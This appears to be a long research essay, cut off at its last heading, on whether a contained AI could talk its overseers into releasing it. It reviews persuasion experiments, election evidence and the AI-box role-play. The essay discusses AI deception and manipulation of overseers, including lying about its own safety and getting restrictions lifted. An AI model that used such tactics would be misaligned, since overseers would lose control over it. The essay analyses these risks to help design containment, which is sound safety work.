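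Chess programs can misjudge a "fortress", a position in which the side with fewer pieces can move its king back and forth forever and the other side can't break through. Beginners can see that the game is a draw, but Stockfish may evaluate it as winning for the stronger side. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn't need to be)* uses such positions to argue that an AI could have blind spots that any beginner would notice and still beat everybody. Finding a question on which an AI misjudges people would thus be weak evidence that it couldn't manipulate them. But a fortress also lets the weaker side hold out against any opponent. Someone who says "I can always refuse" is claiming to have a similar defence, which would work if persuasion couldn't change their wish to refuse.

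### Reasons to expect a low ceiling

The economist Bryan Caplan is confident that the greatest intelligence in the universe couldn't construct ten words that would make him kill himself, because "Words don't work that way." He is probably right, but his example combines a very short message with an act that he has every reason to refuse. Overseers would read far more than ten words, and they might come to think that releasing the AI was right.

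The neuroscientist Erik Hoel argues more generally, in The Intrinsic Perspective's *Superintelligence faces a no-win scenario*, that intelligence is one variable among many once starting positions differ, and that some positions have no winning move. He writes that even an unpractised chess player will beat a superintelligence that has only its king and pawns. In the strategy game StarCraft, he thinks the best human players would probably win consistently if the superintelligence started 30 seconds late. Intelligence seems decisive because we usually compare players who are equal in everything else. Hoel also thinks it often matters less as games become more complex, since noise builds up and plans depend on information nobody has.

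Others argue that complexity makes intelligence more useful. Intelligence stops helping in tic-tac-toe because people have already found all the good moves, but a much larger game should have more good moves that they have missed. On this view, humans deal with the real world about as well as a four-year-old plays their third game of chess. Both arguments seem partly right. More options give a clever player more to find, but the player can find them only by calculation or trial and error, and noise interferes with both. A conversation has enormously many possible moves and gives feedback after every reply, so intelligence helps more there than in a plan that has to work a year later without correction.

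Another argument is that brains may be too chaotic to predict far ahead. In chaotic systems, small errors grow exponentially, which is why weather forecasts become useless after about ten days. Heninger and Johnson point out in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* that better measurement therefore gives only logarithmic returns. If an error grows tenfold every minute, a measurement a million times more precise extends the forecast by just six minutes. Neurons behave chaotically in some conditions. Nobody has established whether the whole brain does so in a way that affects behaviour, but Heninger and Johnson think some important aspects of behaviour are probably inherently unpredictable. If even a superintelligence can't foresee how someone will respond, it will find it harder to control that person precisely over the long term.

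Readers replied that control doesn't require long-range prediction. An expert pinball player can't say where the ball will be in a minute, but keeps it where the flippers can still reach it. An AI in a conversation could adjust to each answer in the same way. One reader pointed out that this works only while the contact lasts, because a chaotic system soon drifts off course when you stop steering it. Chaos therefore gives an overseer little protection during a conversation, but more afterwards if the decision to release the AI has to wait. SoundLogic's change of mind after releasing the AI in the role-play fits this, although ordinary reflection would explain it just as well.

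A text channel also limits what the AI can learn. If an overseer types 2,400 words over a long session, the text compresses to a few kilobytes, while a human brain has roughly a hundred trillion connections. The AI could not reconstruct a particular brain from so little, and would have to rely mostly on what people have in common and what it already knew about the overseer. An attacker who sees only a computer's screen has a similar problem, because machines running very different software can display the same picture, and an attack that works on one will generally fail on the other. But people predict their friends quite well without a full map of their brains, so the limit applies more to exact control than to ordinary influence.

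Practice may be the hardest thing for a persuader to get. A program can play millions of games of chess against itself, but an AI has no simulated people to practise on whose reactions are known to match those of real people, and hiring real people is slow and expensive. Evolution may also have given humans an advantage in persuasion, because for a very long time the ability to persuade others affected how many children people had, whereas skill at higher mathematics didn't. If so, people may be much closer to the limit in persuasion than in mathematics, and AI would overtake them later in persuasion.

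### Five levels of superhuman persuasion

"Superhuman persuasion" can mean anything from being a slightly better salesman to something like remote control. A scale posted on LessWrong separates the possibilities:

1. Subhuman: less persuasive than someone in your personal life or a reasonably good salesman.
2. Ordinary human: about as persuasive as a friend who really wants something, or the best salesman at the local car dealership.
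3. Charismatic leader: able to get people to devote their lives to a cause, as the most persuasive people in history did.
4. Hypnotic: able to achieve a much stronger effect than any human. At level 4a, the AI does this by adapting its message to each of a very large number of people. At level 4b, it gets an individual to do some things they would never normally do, by means that seem incomprehensible.
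5. Arbitrary control: able to make a person do anything their body is capable of.

The scale's author believes that AI has already reached the first level, and would be surprised if anything above 4a were possible. The argument for the top level is that every action a body can perform has some brain state that would produce it, so the AI only has to induce that state. Experimenters have triggered seizures in rats by activating particular neurons. But they had to put light-sensitive proteins into the brain and shine light directly on it, which is very different from showing someone text on a screen. A seizure is also far less coordinated than walking across a room to pick something up.

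Level 4b requires principles of influence that humans have never discovered. Hypnosis seems the most promising example, but hypnotists need a willing and suggestible subject, and according to the usual account they can't make people harm themselves or others. Ordinary persuasion is also easier with a willing subject, such as a car buyer who already wants the car. A person who knows they are dealing with an AI always has a reason to be cautious. Early cinema audiences ducked when a train came towards them on the screen. Films are now far more realistic, but audiences don't flee, because they know they are at the cinema.

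The levels correspond roughly to the three strengths of the claim that an AI could talk its way out. The weak claim, that an AI could sometimes persuade some overseer, requires only level 2. The strong claim, that it could persuade anyone, no matter how determined they are to refuse, seems to require 4b or 5. The scale's author points out that level 4a is of little use to an AI that can talk to only a handful of people, and limiting those contacts may be a box's best protection against persuasion. Somebody who agrees with the author about 4b should therefore reject the strong claim but still worry about which overseers are on duty, since some may be persuadable.

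### Reasons to expect a high ceiling

Yudkowsky set out the opposite view in a dialogue published in 2026 and written two years earlier. Two quiz show contestants, a sceptic and an old hand, guess whether a superintelligence could do various things. The sceptic keeps saying no to the questions about computer hardware, and each time the host replies that human security researchers have already done what the question describes. The old hand correctly says yes to these questions, but also correctly says no when asked about travelling much faster than light.

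One question is whether a superintelligence inside a program could write to a certain area of memory despite a valid mathematical proof that the program never does. The sceptic says no, provided that persuading a person to do it doesn't count. The host agrees to exclude human help, but the correct answer is still yes, because the proof describes how the machine is supposed to behave and a real machine can behave differently. The sceptic's condition matters too. The proof doesn't cover what people might do to the program, so even a perfect one would not protect against an AI that could persuade an outsider to help.

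The last question is what a superintelligence could do to a human mind by talking. The sceptic says that people are stubborn and can decide in advance to refuse, however reasonable or tempting the AI is. The old hand thinks this pictures the AI as a better version of a human persuader. Computer security experts treat a system as a set of parts and search for any path through them. They call it secure when it meets a stated condition whatever input it receives. No such condition holds for people, who sometimes accept invalid arguments, get into states in which they harm themselves or others, and pass bad ideas to one another. The old hand adds that people who believe nothing could persuade them will see no need for other precautions, and that an AI would benefit from this belief.

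Human minds don't meet the security condition that no input ever causes a failure, but one minor failure is enough to break that condition. A single flaw in an operating system can give an attacker complete control, whereas junk food, which could also be called an exploit of the human brain, makes people eat somewhat more than they otherwise would. Vincent Ginis, a professor at VUB, a university in Brussels, writes that software has an intended function and human cognition does not, so it is much less clear what counts as exploiting cognition. He also thinks the victims are often the last to notice, and sometimes don't notice even in hindsight, which favours the attacker.

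The quiz also uses a selected set of questions. All but one of the correct answers follow from what people or living cells have already done, as the old hand admits. The quiz is meant as a warning against the habit of concluding that something is impossible because you can't immediately see how to do it. It works well for that purpose, but it can't show that every hard-looking task is possible. Its only demonstration of persuasion is the AI-box experiment.

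Bengio and colleagues, in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), compare persuasion with the board game Go, where AI systems beat the best players with strategies that none of them had envisioned. They argue that people have some defences against manipulation by other people, but that a superintelligence could plausibly discover methods quite unlike the ones those defences evolved or developed to meet. The history of Go is good evidence that thousands of years of human practice can leave strong strategies undiscovered. However, a Go program can test any idea repeatedly with almost no downside, and the rules determine exactly who won. An AI that talks to hundreds of millions of people gets somewhat similar practice and feedback, but one that has been confined since it was built does not.

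In *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion*, Linch (2026) defines superhuman persuasion as being meaningfully better than the best humans in several important respects, such as an AI substantially better than Bill Clinton at politics or Zhou Enlai at diplomacy. The argument doesn't rely on anything as strange as hypnosis. Linch puts current AI systems well within the human range and thinks they are reasonably likely to go well beyond it in the near future. While finishing the essay, however, Linch came to think it somewhat less likely that superhuman persuasion will arrive before AI research is fully automated. On the five-level scale, Linch's superhuman persuader would be above level 3 but wouldn't need 4b, so a person could accept both most of this argument and the low ceiling.

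### Would slightly better than the best humans be enough?

The essay *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* argues that the upper limit on persuasive ability hardly matters. Lenin, Hitler and Bonaparte each took control of a large country without superhuman ability, and an AI slightly better at persuasion than they were could help human allies do the same. The concern therefore doesn't require an AI that can talk anyone into anything.

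The friend's objection was that there is something like an efficient market for power. People notice when something is odd and push back, whereas software stays vulnerable until somebody repairs it. A related objection is that these leaders owed their success to circumstances. Lenin failed for years until a war gave him an opportunity. We also have no good examples of a politician who rose to power repeatedly in quite different societies, which a general talent for gaining power should make possible. If a leader's success depends on circumstances, being cleverer than Lenin wouldn't reliably produce another revolution.

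The essay replies that an AI can also wait for its moment, that it could back many people at once and keep supporting those who make progress, and that Lenin and Hitler both wrote about their plans years before carrying them out. The last point is weaker than it looks, because many people have published plans to take over a country, and the essay concedes that most people with such ambitions fail. To know how much talent contributed, we would have to compare those who succeeded with those who failed, but the three examples are all people who succeeded.

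The argument doesn't apply very well to a boxed AI, whatever its merits for AI in general. Backing many people requires access to many people, and a containment scheme can deny that access much more easily than it can change how persuadable its overseers are. But even a boxed AI would need no more than human ability to win over a susceptible overseer. The essay also notes that a single convert could matter a great deal if that person ran an AI company.

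### How far the comparison with games holds

The games support the claim that intelligence helps less as moves are restricted. An extra queen turned a one-in-a-million chance against Stockfish into nine wins out of ten, and moves in tic-tac-toe are so restricted that no opponent can beat correct play. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar effect in persuasion. Expert persuaders who had been coached lost to the unrestricted AI but could match it when it had to reply at human speed and in messages of human length. Yudkowsky's opponents are therefore right that no amount of intelligence guarantees a win from every starting position, but Leela's results should make them cautious about saying which positions are safe.

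All of this assumes that somebody enforces the restriction. When titotal removed Stockfish's queen, the website made sure that it stayed off the board. The theorem about interactive proofs likewise holds only while the prover can't see the checker's coin. In a containment scheme, the overseers withhold things like network access, more computing power and the chance to talk to more people. Unlike a chess program, which can't ask its opponent to put the queen back, the AI can try to persuade the overseers to lift these restrictions.

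The overseers may also remove the handicap themselves, without being asked. One of Hoel's readers thought an AI was less likely to fight its way out of an underground box than to be handed control because it made better decisions than people. Hoel's example of an unwinnable position is a superintelligence with a single unit on a map full of human bases. An AI whose makers have already connected it to the internet and given it access to their customers' accounts starts with much more.

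## How persuasive are AI systems in experiments?

Researchers measure how persuasive AI is by paying strangers to chat with a language model, then recording whether the conversation changed their opinions, their quiz answers or how much they gave to charity. Some of these experiments also include human persuaders or restrict what the AI may do. This makes them useful for considering which tactics count as cheating, although the participants weren't guarding anything dangerous.

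### AI against debaters and canvassers

The most thorough comparison of AI with skilled human persuaders is *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, by Hackenburg and colleagues, who work mainly at the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). The paper, revised under this title in November 2026, reports four experiments with 6,923 listeners and 18,978 conversations. The researchers registered their plans for each experiment before collecting the data.

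The first three experiments were about political opinions. A listener rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, had a text chat with an AI or a person who argued for it, and then rated it again. The researchers didn't tell listeners whether their partner was an AI or a person. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics. A persuader's effect is how much more their listeners agreed with the proposal after the chat than the control group did, in percentage points.

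The human opponents were meant to be hard to beat. Some had come through a four-round persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants. The 56 debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters chose the ten policies that everybody argued about, and the researchers paid them for about eight hours of preparation. The 19 canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers. The best persuader in each of these groups won £1,000.

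| Human persuaders | Their effect (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in the tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI shifted its listeners' views by about 13 points. Among listeners who had opposed the policy, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a person, depending on the human group. Because averages could hide a few very persuasive people, the researchers also estimated an effect for each of the 275 human persuaders in the first two experiments. The best of them, a coached debater, had an estimated effect of 9.9 points, four points below the AI's.

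Others have found effects of similar size on voters. Waldron (2026), in *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters*, describes experiments in four countries. In many of these experiments, chatbots moved opposition voters' preferences by 10 points or more. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) compares AI with ordinary campaign advertisements and concludes that AI can be a powerful alternative.

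Hackenburg's team then invited the debaters back for coaching to help them catch up with the AI, and 43 accepted. Over two four-hour sessions, they could talk to the AI that had beaten them, see how far each of their own conversations had moved the listener, and look up what the AI would have said at any point. Afterwards they wrote 19% more words per message and made 54% more factual claims per conversation, but their persuasiveness rose by only 1.0 point, which could easily be chance. When the researchers compared people and AI within each experiment, the AI led by 6.0 points before the coaching and 4.1 after it.

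The coaching taught people to persuade, but an overseer needs to resist persuasion. The experiment didn't test whether eight hours with the same tool would help with that.

### Holding the AI to human speed and length

The AI could write longer replies, and write them faster, than a human could with any amount of practice. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in less than a second, while the debaters' averaged 54 words and took 95 seconds. In the second experiment, the researchers therefore added a version of the AI that had to wait about as long as a debater before each reply. They also adjusted its instructions every day to keep the average length of its messages close to that of the debaters'. With both limits, the AI's lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to 0.0, give or take about 1.7.

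The limits also cut the number of checkable factual claims the AI made per conversation from about 37 to about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, those whose conversations contained more claims were more persuasive, and the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasion between groups. After adjusting for this, the researchers found no clear difference between AI and people. Listeners' ratings fit this explanation. They rated the limited AI about 12 points lower on both the strength of its arguments and how much they learned from it, but only about 7 points lower on how well understood they felt.

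The AI's lead thus most likely came from the amount of information it gave. But the researchers changed speed and length together, so we can't tell which mattered more. They also didn't vary the number of claims separately from either.

Overseers could easily impose these limits on a contained AI, because they can cap the length and speed of its messages without understanding them. Even with the limits, the AI in the experiment was as persuasive as the coached debaters, who moved their listeners by nearly ten points. The cap removed the advantage the AI got from writing more and left it about as persuasive per word as a champion debater. A superintelligence would presumably be more persuasive per word, so it might still outperform human debaters under the same cap.

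### Training, personal information and false claims

Several of the same researchers had earlier compared 19 AI models in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), later published in *Science*. They tested the models on 707 political issues and collected 76,977 responses from people in the UK.

Further training raised a model's persuasiveness by as much as 51%. Instructing a model to concentrate on facts and evidence raised it by 27% compared with just telling it to be persuasive. Size made less difference. The researchers estimated that a model built with ten times as much computing power would gain 1.6 points. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o differed by 3.5 points, despite being the same size and coming out only seven months apart. Leela's improvement at odds chess is a close parallel, because it also came from training for the task after general strength had not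 been enough. Overseers who found one version of an AI unpersuasive would therefore have to test the next one as well.

Personal information about the listener increased the models' persuasive effect by an average of only 0.43 points. Some models received the listener's original opinion and reasons, and in some cases also their age, education, politics and trust in AI. The small gain seems to count against the idea that an AI would win by finding the one argument that suits a particular overseer. But every model in the study could already adapt to what the listener typed, so the gain measures only what a short file on the person adds. An AI that had worked with the same overseer for months would know things about them that such a file would not include.

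The more persuasive models also tended to be less accurate. When the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to concentrate on facts, the share of its claims that were accurate dropped from 78% to 62%. They also picked out the 500 conversations whose combination of model, training and instructions should have been the most persuasive. Those conversations moved people by 15.9 points, compared with an average of 9.4, and by 26.5 points among people who had initially disagreed. About 30% of the claims in them were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average.

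The evidence that lying makes AI systems more persuasive is poor. When the researchers told one model to use made-up information, it made more false claims but did not become more persuasive. AISI's *How do AI models persuade?* suggests that a model trying to state many facts eventually runs out of reliable ones and makes false claims as a result. In the later experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, listeners were also bad at noticing false claims. Whether they thought their partner had lied or made things up had almost no relation to the share of their partner's claims that were false.

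A rule against false statements would therefore have made these models only slightly less persuasive. It might have a larger effect on an AI in a box. An argument about British policy can draw on plenty of true facts whichever side it supports, but an unsafe AI that wants people to think it is safe may have few.

### Arguing for right and wrong answers

Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2026), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, tested deception more directly by using questions with known answers. Quiz takers earned money for answering ten two-choice questions correctly. Some worked alone, and the others chatted with a persuader, either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person paid for succeeding. For each question, the persuader was randomly assigned to argue for the right or wrong answer. The quiz takers knew that their partner could be a human or an AI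 and that its advice "may or may not be helpful".

| Persuader | Arguing for | Quiz takers who gave that answer | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 70.2% |
| Claude | The right answer | 88.6% | 82.4% |
| Human | The right answer | 85.1% | 78.0% |
| Claude | The wrong answer | 45.7% | 55.1% |
| Human | The wrong answer | 35.4% | 62.4% |

The last column is a fairer measure than the third, where honest persuasion looks almost twice as powerful as deception, because most people would have chosen the right answer without help. Claude raised accuracy by 12.2 points, relative to people who worked alone, when it argued for the truth and lowered it by 15.1 points when it argued against it. Since people working alone already got 70% right, there was more room to push accuracy down than up, so the two effects may be about equal.

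Claude outperformed the human persuaders by 10.3 points when both had to mislead and by 3.5 points when they didn't. In a follow-up, DeepSeek v3 outperformed people only at misleading. This is weaker evidence because the follow-up reused the first experiment's human comparison group. Both models are now old, and there is no reason to think that newer ones are worse at this.

Claude started about 13 points ahead of the human persuaders but lost about one point with each quiz question, while the humans stayed level. Most of the decline was on questions where Claude argued for the wrong answer. Compliance with Claude fell from 72.6% to 60.5% after a quiz taker had stayed at least 80% confident of the right answer while Claude argued against it. The same experience with a human persuader made no significant difference. Liu and colleagues hadn't planned this analysis, but it suggests that people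 who catch an AI in a falsehood start to discount what it tells them.

That is somewhat reassuring for overseers, who can ask an AI questions they already know the answers to. But about half of Claude's advice in the quiz was wrong by design, so an attentive quiz taker soon had reason to be suspicious. Overseers would get no such warning from an AI that told the truth for a year and then lied once about its own safety, and they wouldn't already know the correct answer to that question.

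### Seven older studies that found no difference

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies with 17,422 participants and found that AI and people were about equally persuasive. The average difference was 0.02 standard deviations in the AI's favour, with an uncertainty range from about 0.05 in favour of humans to 0.09 in favour of AI. One of the seven studies was an earlier version of the quiz experiment.

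The contrast with the newer results is partly due to the age of the models. The search for studies ended in May 2025, and five of the twelve comparisons used GPT-3 or GPT-3.5. The format probably matters too. In seven of the comparisons, listeners read a single message and couldn't reply. People can take as long as they like to write one message, so the AI gains nothing from being fast, and in five cases both sides' messages were under 200 words. The coached debaters tied with the AI under similar conditions.

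The studies' results differed a lot, so the average may not describe any of them well. When Hölbling and colleagues considered the model, topic and format together, AI did much better against humans in conversations than in single messages. They warn that this analysis fits many factors to only twelve data points. In the same analysis, GPT-3 came out as more persuasive than GPT-4, which is another good reason for caution.

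### When the AI asked for money

An overseer who agrees with the AI must still act before it can escape. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier work which found that AI's effects on people's attitudes could be uncorrelated with its effects on their actions, and that conversations full of information were less effective at getting people to take political action. Hackenburg's team therefore gave the AI different instructions for their fourth experiment, which measured donations.

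In one experiment, 2,888 people each received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. Before deciding, they chatted with either Claude Opus 4.6 or a professional canvasser, whose firm had raised more than £800,000 for the same charity between 2016 and 2023. A control group chatted with an AI about something else. Compared with the control group, the canvassers increased the average gift by 6.6 pence and Claude increased it by 21.3 pence.

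Part of the AI's lead over the professionals came from people who would have donated after talking to either but gave more after talking to the AI. Among those who donated, the average gift was 12.9 pence higher with the AI. The share of people who gave anything was 6.0 percentage points higher. If releasing an AI is all-or-nothing, the decision is more like choosing whether to give, so the difference in the share of donors is the closer comparison. For an AI that asked for a little more access each week, the closer comparison is the difference in how much donors gave.

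AI can have larger effects when the choice is easier. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), participants picked one of five books. Random choice would have led 20% of them to a sponsored book, but between 22.4% and 61.2% picked one, depending on the experimental condition. Somebody who is going to pick a book anyway has little reason to resist a suggestion, whereas an overseer's job is to resist persuasion.

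The effects also faded. In September 2026, Hackenburg's team contacted their listeners again, between five and ten months after the political conversations. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. People who had taken part in the donation experiment received another £1, and neither the AI nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on how much of it they gave away.

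This gives only weak support for making overseers wait before they act on a decision to release. An overseer could probably impose a delay of days or weeks, and the follow-up doesn't show how much of the effect remains by then. It does suggest that an AI would have to keep talking to somebody to keep them on its side for a year.

### Listeners who were free to leave

In the role-play, the gatekeeper has to stay for at least two hours, whereas listeners in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments could end the chat at any point after two exchanges. Being free to leave gave them little protection, since the typical listener in the political experiments stayed for six exchanges, or about 14 minutes. The AI also kept people talking for longer than the debaters did, even when it had to write at human speed. In the coaching experiment, its conversations averaged about 6.5 exchanges, compared with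 4.7 for the coached debaters.

The researchers paid these people about £12 an hour, and it is uncertain whether anyone would sit through such conversations unpaid. The experiments also didn't randomly assign some listeners to stay and let others leave, so we can't tell from them how much difference the duty to stay makes. The closest evidence is from *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, which found that a conversation with an AI changed people's views significantly more than a single written message from one. An overseer who reads the AI's reports and never replies would probably be harder to persuade than one who discusses them with it.

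### Why points on a scale don't give a chance of release

None of these studies measured whether an AI can persuade a trained and forewarned overseer to do something forbidden and irreversible when they have much to lose. The listeners in the political experiments were paid survey participants who were free to change their minds and lost nothing by doing so. In the donation experiment, the most participants could lose was £1. An overseer would also know they were talking to an AI, whereas Hackenburg's team didn't tell their listeners. Warnings may matter, since DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) found in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* that calling a model biased made it less persuasive.

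Some of the differences gave the humans in the experiments an advantage. The AI had 15 minutes with each listener, had nothing of its own to offer in exchange, and was far less capable than a superintelligence. So the experiments may overstate or understate the danger to a real box by an unknown amount.

A 13-point shift doesn't mean roughly a 13% chance of release. Suppose 100 overseers rate their willingness to release an AI from 0 to 100, and anyone whose rating goes above 90 will release it. The AI talks to all of them, and their average rating rises by 13 points. We can't work out from that average how many of them are now above 90.

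| Before the conversation | After the conversation | Overseers who release it |
|---|---|---|
| All at 10 | All at 23 | 0 |
| All at 10 | 85 still at 10, 15 at 97 | 15 |
| All at 80 | All at 93 | 100 |

The average shift can be the same whether the AI moved everyone a little or a few people a long way, and it doesn't depend on how close people were to acting. It also doesn't limit how much their actions can change. In Kamenica and Gentzkow's example, the judge's average belief doesn't shift at all, but the judge convicts 60% of defendants instead of none.

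The 48% of opponents who came to support a policy are closer to what an overseer would want to know, because that figure counts people who crossed the midpoint of an opinion scale. But to use this figure to estimate how likely an overseer is to release an AI, we would need to know how strongly a person must agree before they break a rule they have promised to keep, and political surveys don't measure that. An overseer might become convinced that the AI deserves to go free but still refuse because the decision isn't theirs alone, or might release it just to end the conversation, without having changed their opinion.

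A more direct test would use professional guards. The researchers would tell them that an AI was going to try to make them break a particular rule, make them lose something they cared about if they broke it, and count how many did. Irreversible harm is the only feature the researchers would have to fake. They would also need many guards, because if 300 took part and all refused, the true rate of giving in could still be as high as 1%, which is the chance that worried the commenter who argued with Shulman about boxing.

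## Does persuasion by AI work outside the laboratory?

Nobody has run that experiment on guards, but campaigns and governments have had persuasive AI for several years and have had plenty of reason to use it. If it persuaded the public as well as it persuades paid volunteers, there should be signs by now. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) looked for them two weeks after the American midterm elections and found almost none.

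### Elections and influence campaigns

According to Tadepalli, campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements for the midterms. Republicans did about 90% of the spending and lost heavily. If the ads had won people over late in the campaign, Republicans should have done better than the polls predicted, but the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races.

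This is weak evidence about AI as a persuader. An ad made with AI can't answer a viewer's objections, whereas the most striking laboratory results come from conversations. Polls can also be wrong for many reasons, and Republicans might have lost by more without the ads.

A few campaigns used chatbots to canvass voters by text message, which is much closer to the experiments. One reported that 1.7% of the voters it targeted replied, and that 10–20% of those who replied stayed engaged for an hour or more. Out of 100,000 voters, that would be 1,700 replies and 170 to 340 long conversations. Tadepalli reasonably considers this far from powerful. But an hour is much longer than the typical conversation in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, even though those participants were paid. An hour of texting may contain few messages, but getting a reply still seems to have been the hard part. The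 figures don't show whether the people who stayed changed their minds.

Foreign propaganda made with AI has done no better. OpenAI's first report on the subject, from 2024, covered five covert operations that had used its models. None scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far campaigns spread, and many had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was answering. However, OpenAI could report only the operations it had caught, and the models of 2024 are now old. Tadepalli also mentions hundreds of fake accounts that argued for letting Nvidia sell its chips to China, and doubts that they changed anyone's mind, but this is only an impression.

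### What it costs to start a conversation

*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) estimates what a campaign would pay to persuade one voter with a chatbot. A political science journal published the study in 2026.

In one experiment on 5,198 people, some chatted with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which argued that illegal immigrants should be eligible for in-state tuition at state colleges. Others watched a three-minute video in which a teacher made the same case. The chat and the video each raised support by about 13 percentage points immediately, and the increase was still about 5 points some five weeks later. In a second experiment, a newer model did no better than ordinary campaign ads of 30 to 60 seconds.

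The researchers had to guess how much of each effect would remain outside a survey in order to turn these effects into a price. For the video, they asked 12 experts, whose median guess was 14%, and used the lowest guess, 1%. For the chatbot, they assumed that the whole effect would remain. They then bought ads on Meta's platforms to find out how many people would agree to talk to the chatbot.

| Method | Cost per view or conversation | Assumed lasting effect (points) | Cost per persuaded voter |
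|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube ad that viewers can't skip | $0.05 | 0.05 | $100 |
| Meta ad inviting people to chat | $3.68 | 5 | $74 |
| Meta ad offering $1 to chat | $2.64 | 5 | $53 |
| Paid survey site | $2.39 | 5 | $48 |

The chatbot's advantage in this table depends almost entirely on those two assumptions. If 14% of the video's effect survived instead of 1%, the video would cost about $7 per persuaded voter, far less than any of the chatbots. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they may have overstated the chatbot's effect, since people from the survey site were more persuadable or more willing to engage than people who came through the Meta ads. Hedrih (2026), in *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?*, adds that participants may have seen the AI as more neutral because it was part of a scientific study.

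Of 8,253 people who saw the ad offering $1, only 73 sent the chatbot two messages or more. At that rate, showing the ad to 130 million Americans would produce about 1.1 million conversations and 57,000 votes. But the survey site has only about 110,000 American users, and a campaign that talked to all of them would gain 5,500 votes. A month of YouTube ads could reach 42 million people and gain 21,000. The researchers assumed that a conversation is 100 times as effective as a video, but fewer than one person in 100 was willing to have one, so for every 10,000 people who see an ad, the chatbot gains about four votes and the video gains five.

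### Which explanations would protect an overseer?

Tadepalli argues that experiments make persuasion unusually easy because the participants have already agreed to pay attention, whereas a real canvasser has to keep people from shutting the door. Simon likewise thinks that persuading people is easy compared with getting their attention. That difficulty may explain most of the gap between experiments and elections, but it doesn't protect an overseer. Because the overseer's job is to read what the AI writes, the AI already has the attention that the campaigns in Chen and colleagues' study could hardly buy.

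An experiment outside the laboratory supports this explanation. *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch, 2026) describes how researchers in Zurich covertly ran AI accounts on a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to change it. The accounts were more persuasive than about 98% of the forum's real users. When OpenAI had paid raters judge the same kind of arguments by the same model, GPT-4o, the model outperformed only about 78% of users. The accounts also used false identities, and the researchers scrapped the study after a backlash. So AI can persuade people in ordinary life if they have asked to hear the other side, as the forum's users had but an overseer hasn't. Linch still gives more weight to AI's apparently small effects in the world, and places its overall persuasiveness between that of a median person and a median professional.

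People can also stop listening. A bored or annoyed voter can close the chat, and an overseer can hand over to a colleague. But the AI is only useful to its makers if somebody keeps reading what it writes.

Rival messages may also explain the missing effects. Most experiments present only one side, but voters hear from both parties, whose campaigns may cancel each other out. An overseer would have this protection only if the containment scheme provided it, for instance through colleagues paid to disagree or a second AI that argues the opposite case, neither of which the gatekeeper in the AI-box experiment has.

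Tadepalli also suspects that people who volunteer for these studies don't hold their beliefs strongly and trust the AI by default. If so, overseers should be harder to persuade, because they know why they must refuse and have reason to distrust what they read. Simon agrees that an existing view is hard to shift. This is the most reassuring explanation for overseers, but it depends on their staying suspicious of a system that may have been helpful every day for a year.

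Knowing that the speaker is an AI may not protect people from persuasion as much as one would expect. Tomaino (2026), in *From People to Prompts*, describes studies in which people discussed matters of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. The researchers told some participants they were talking to an AI and others they were talking to a person, but a language model wrote all the replies. Participants who believed they were talking to an AI argued back less and were persuaded more. Many thought an AI has no real opinion to change, so they saw little point in arguing with it. Chen and colleagues, by contrast, found no difference in persuasiveness between a chatbot that called itself an AI and one that claimed to be human. Their topic was immigration, on which people probably have firmer views. An overseer who reads an AI's case without arguing back,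 because they see no point in debating a machine, may still be giving up a defence they would use against a person.

### Blake Lemoine and LaMDA

In 2021 Lemoine, a Google engineer, tested LaMDA, the company's experimental chatbot, for discriminatory and hateful language. His conversations with it convinced him that it was sentient. In April 2022 he sent executives a document arguing this, and Google's reviewers rejected the claim. He found a lawyer to represent LaMDA (at its request, he said) and spoke to a representative of a congressional committee. Google put him on paid leave in June for breaking its confidentiality rules. He then went to the press and published an edited transcript, and Google dismissed him in July.

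LaMDA, an AI much weaker than today's, won over someone whose job was to look for its faults, and he risked his career for it. But he had no apparent power to release it. He talked to it, brought an outsider into the conversation and told the world about it. LaMDA stayed on Google's machines, and the company didn't change its decisions about it.

Nothing public suggests that LaMDA was trying to recruit Lemoine. Google had trained it to continue conversations in a sensible and interesting way, and a system like that tends to go along with whatever its partner assumes. Early in the published transcript, Lemoine said he assumed LaMDA would like more people at Google to know it was sentient and asked whether that was true, and LaMDA agreed. Lemoine, who is also a priest, said he had reached his conclusion as a priest, not as a scientist, so he may have been unusually open to the idea that it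 was sentient.

Google said that hundreds of its researchers and engineers had talked to LaMDA and that it knew of nobody else who had made such claims. One person in several hundred is a low rate, but it would matter a great deal if any one of them could release the AI.

### The campaign to bring back GPT-4o

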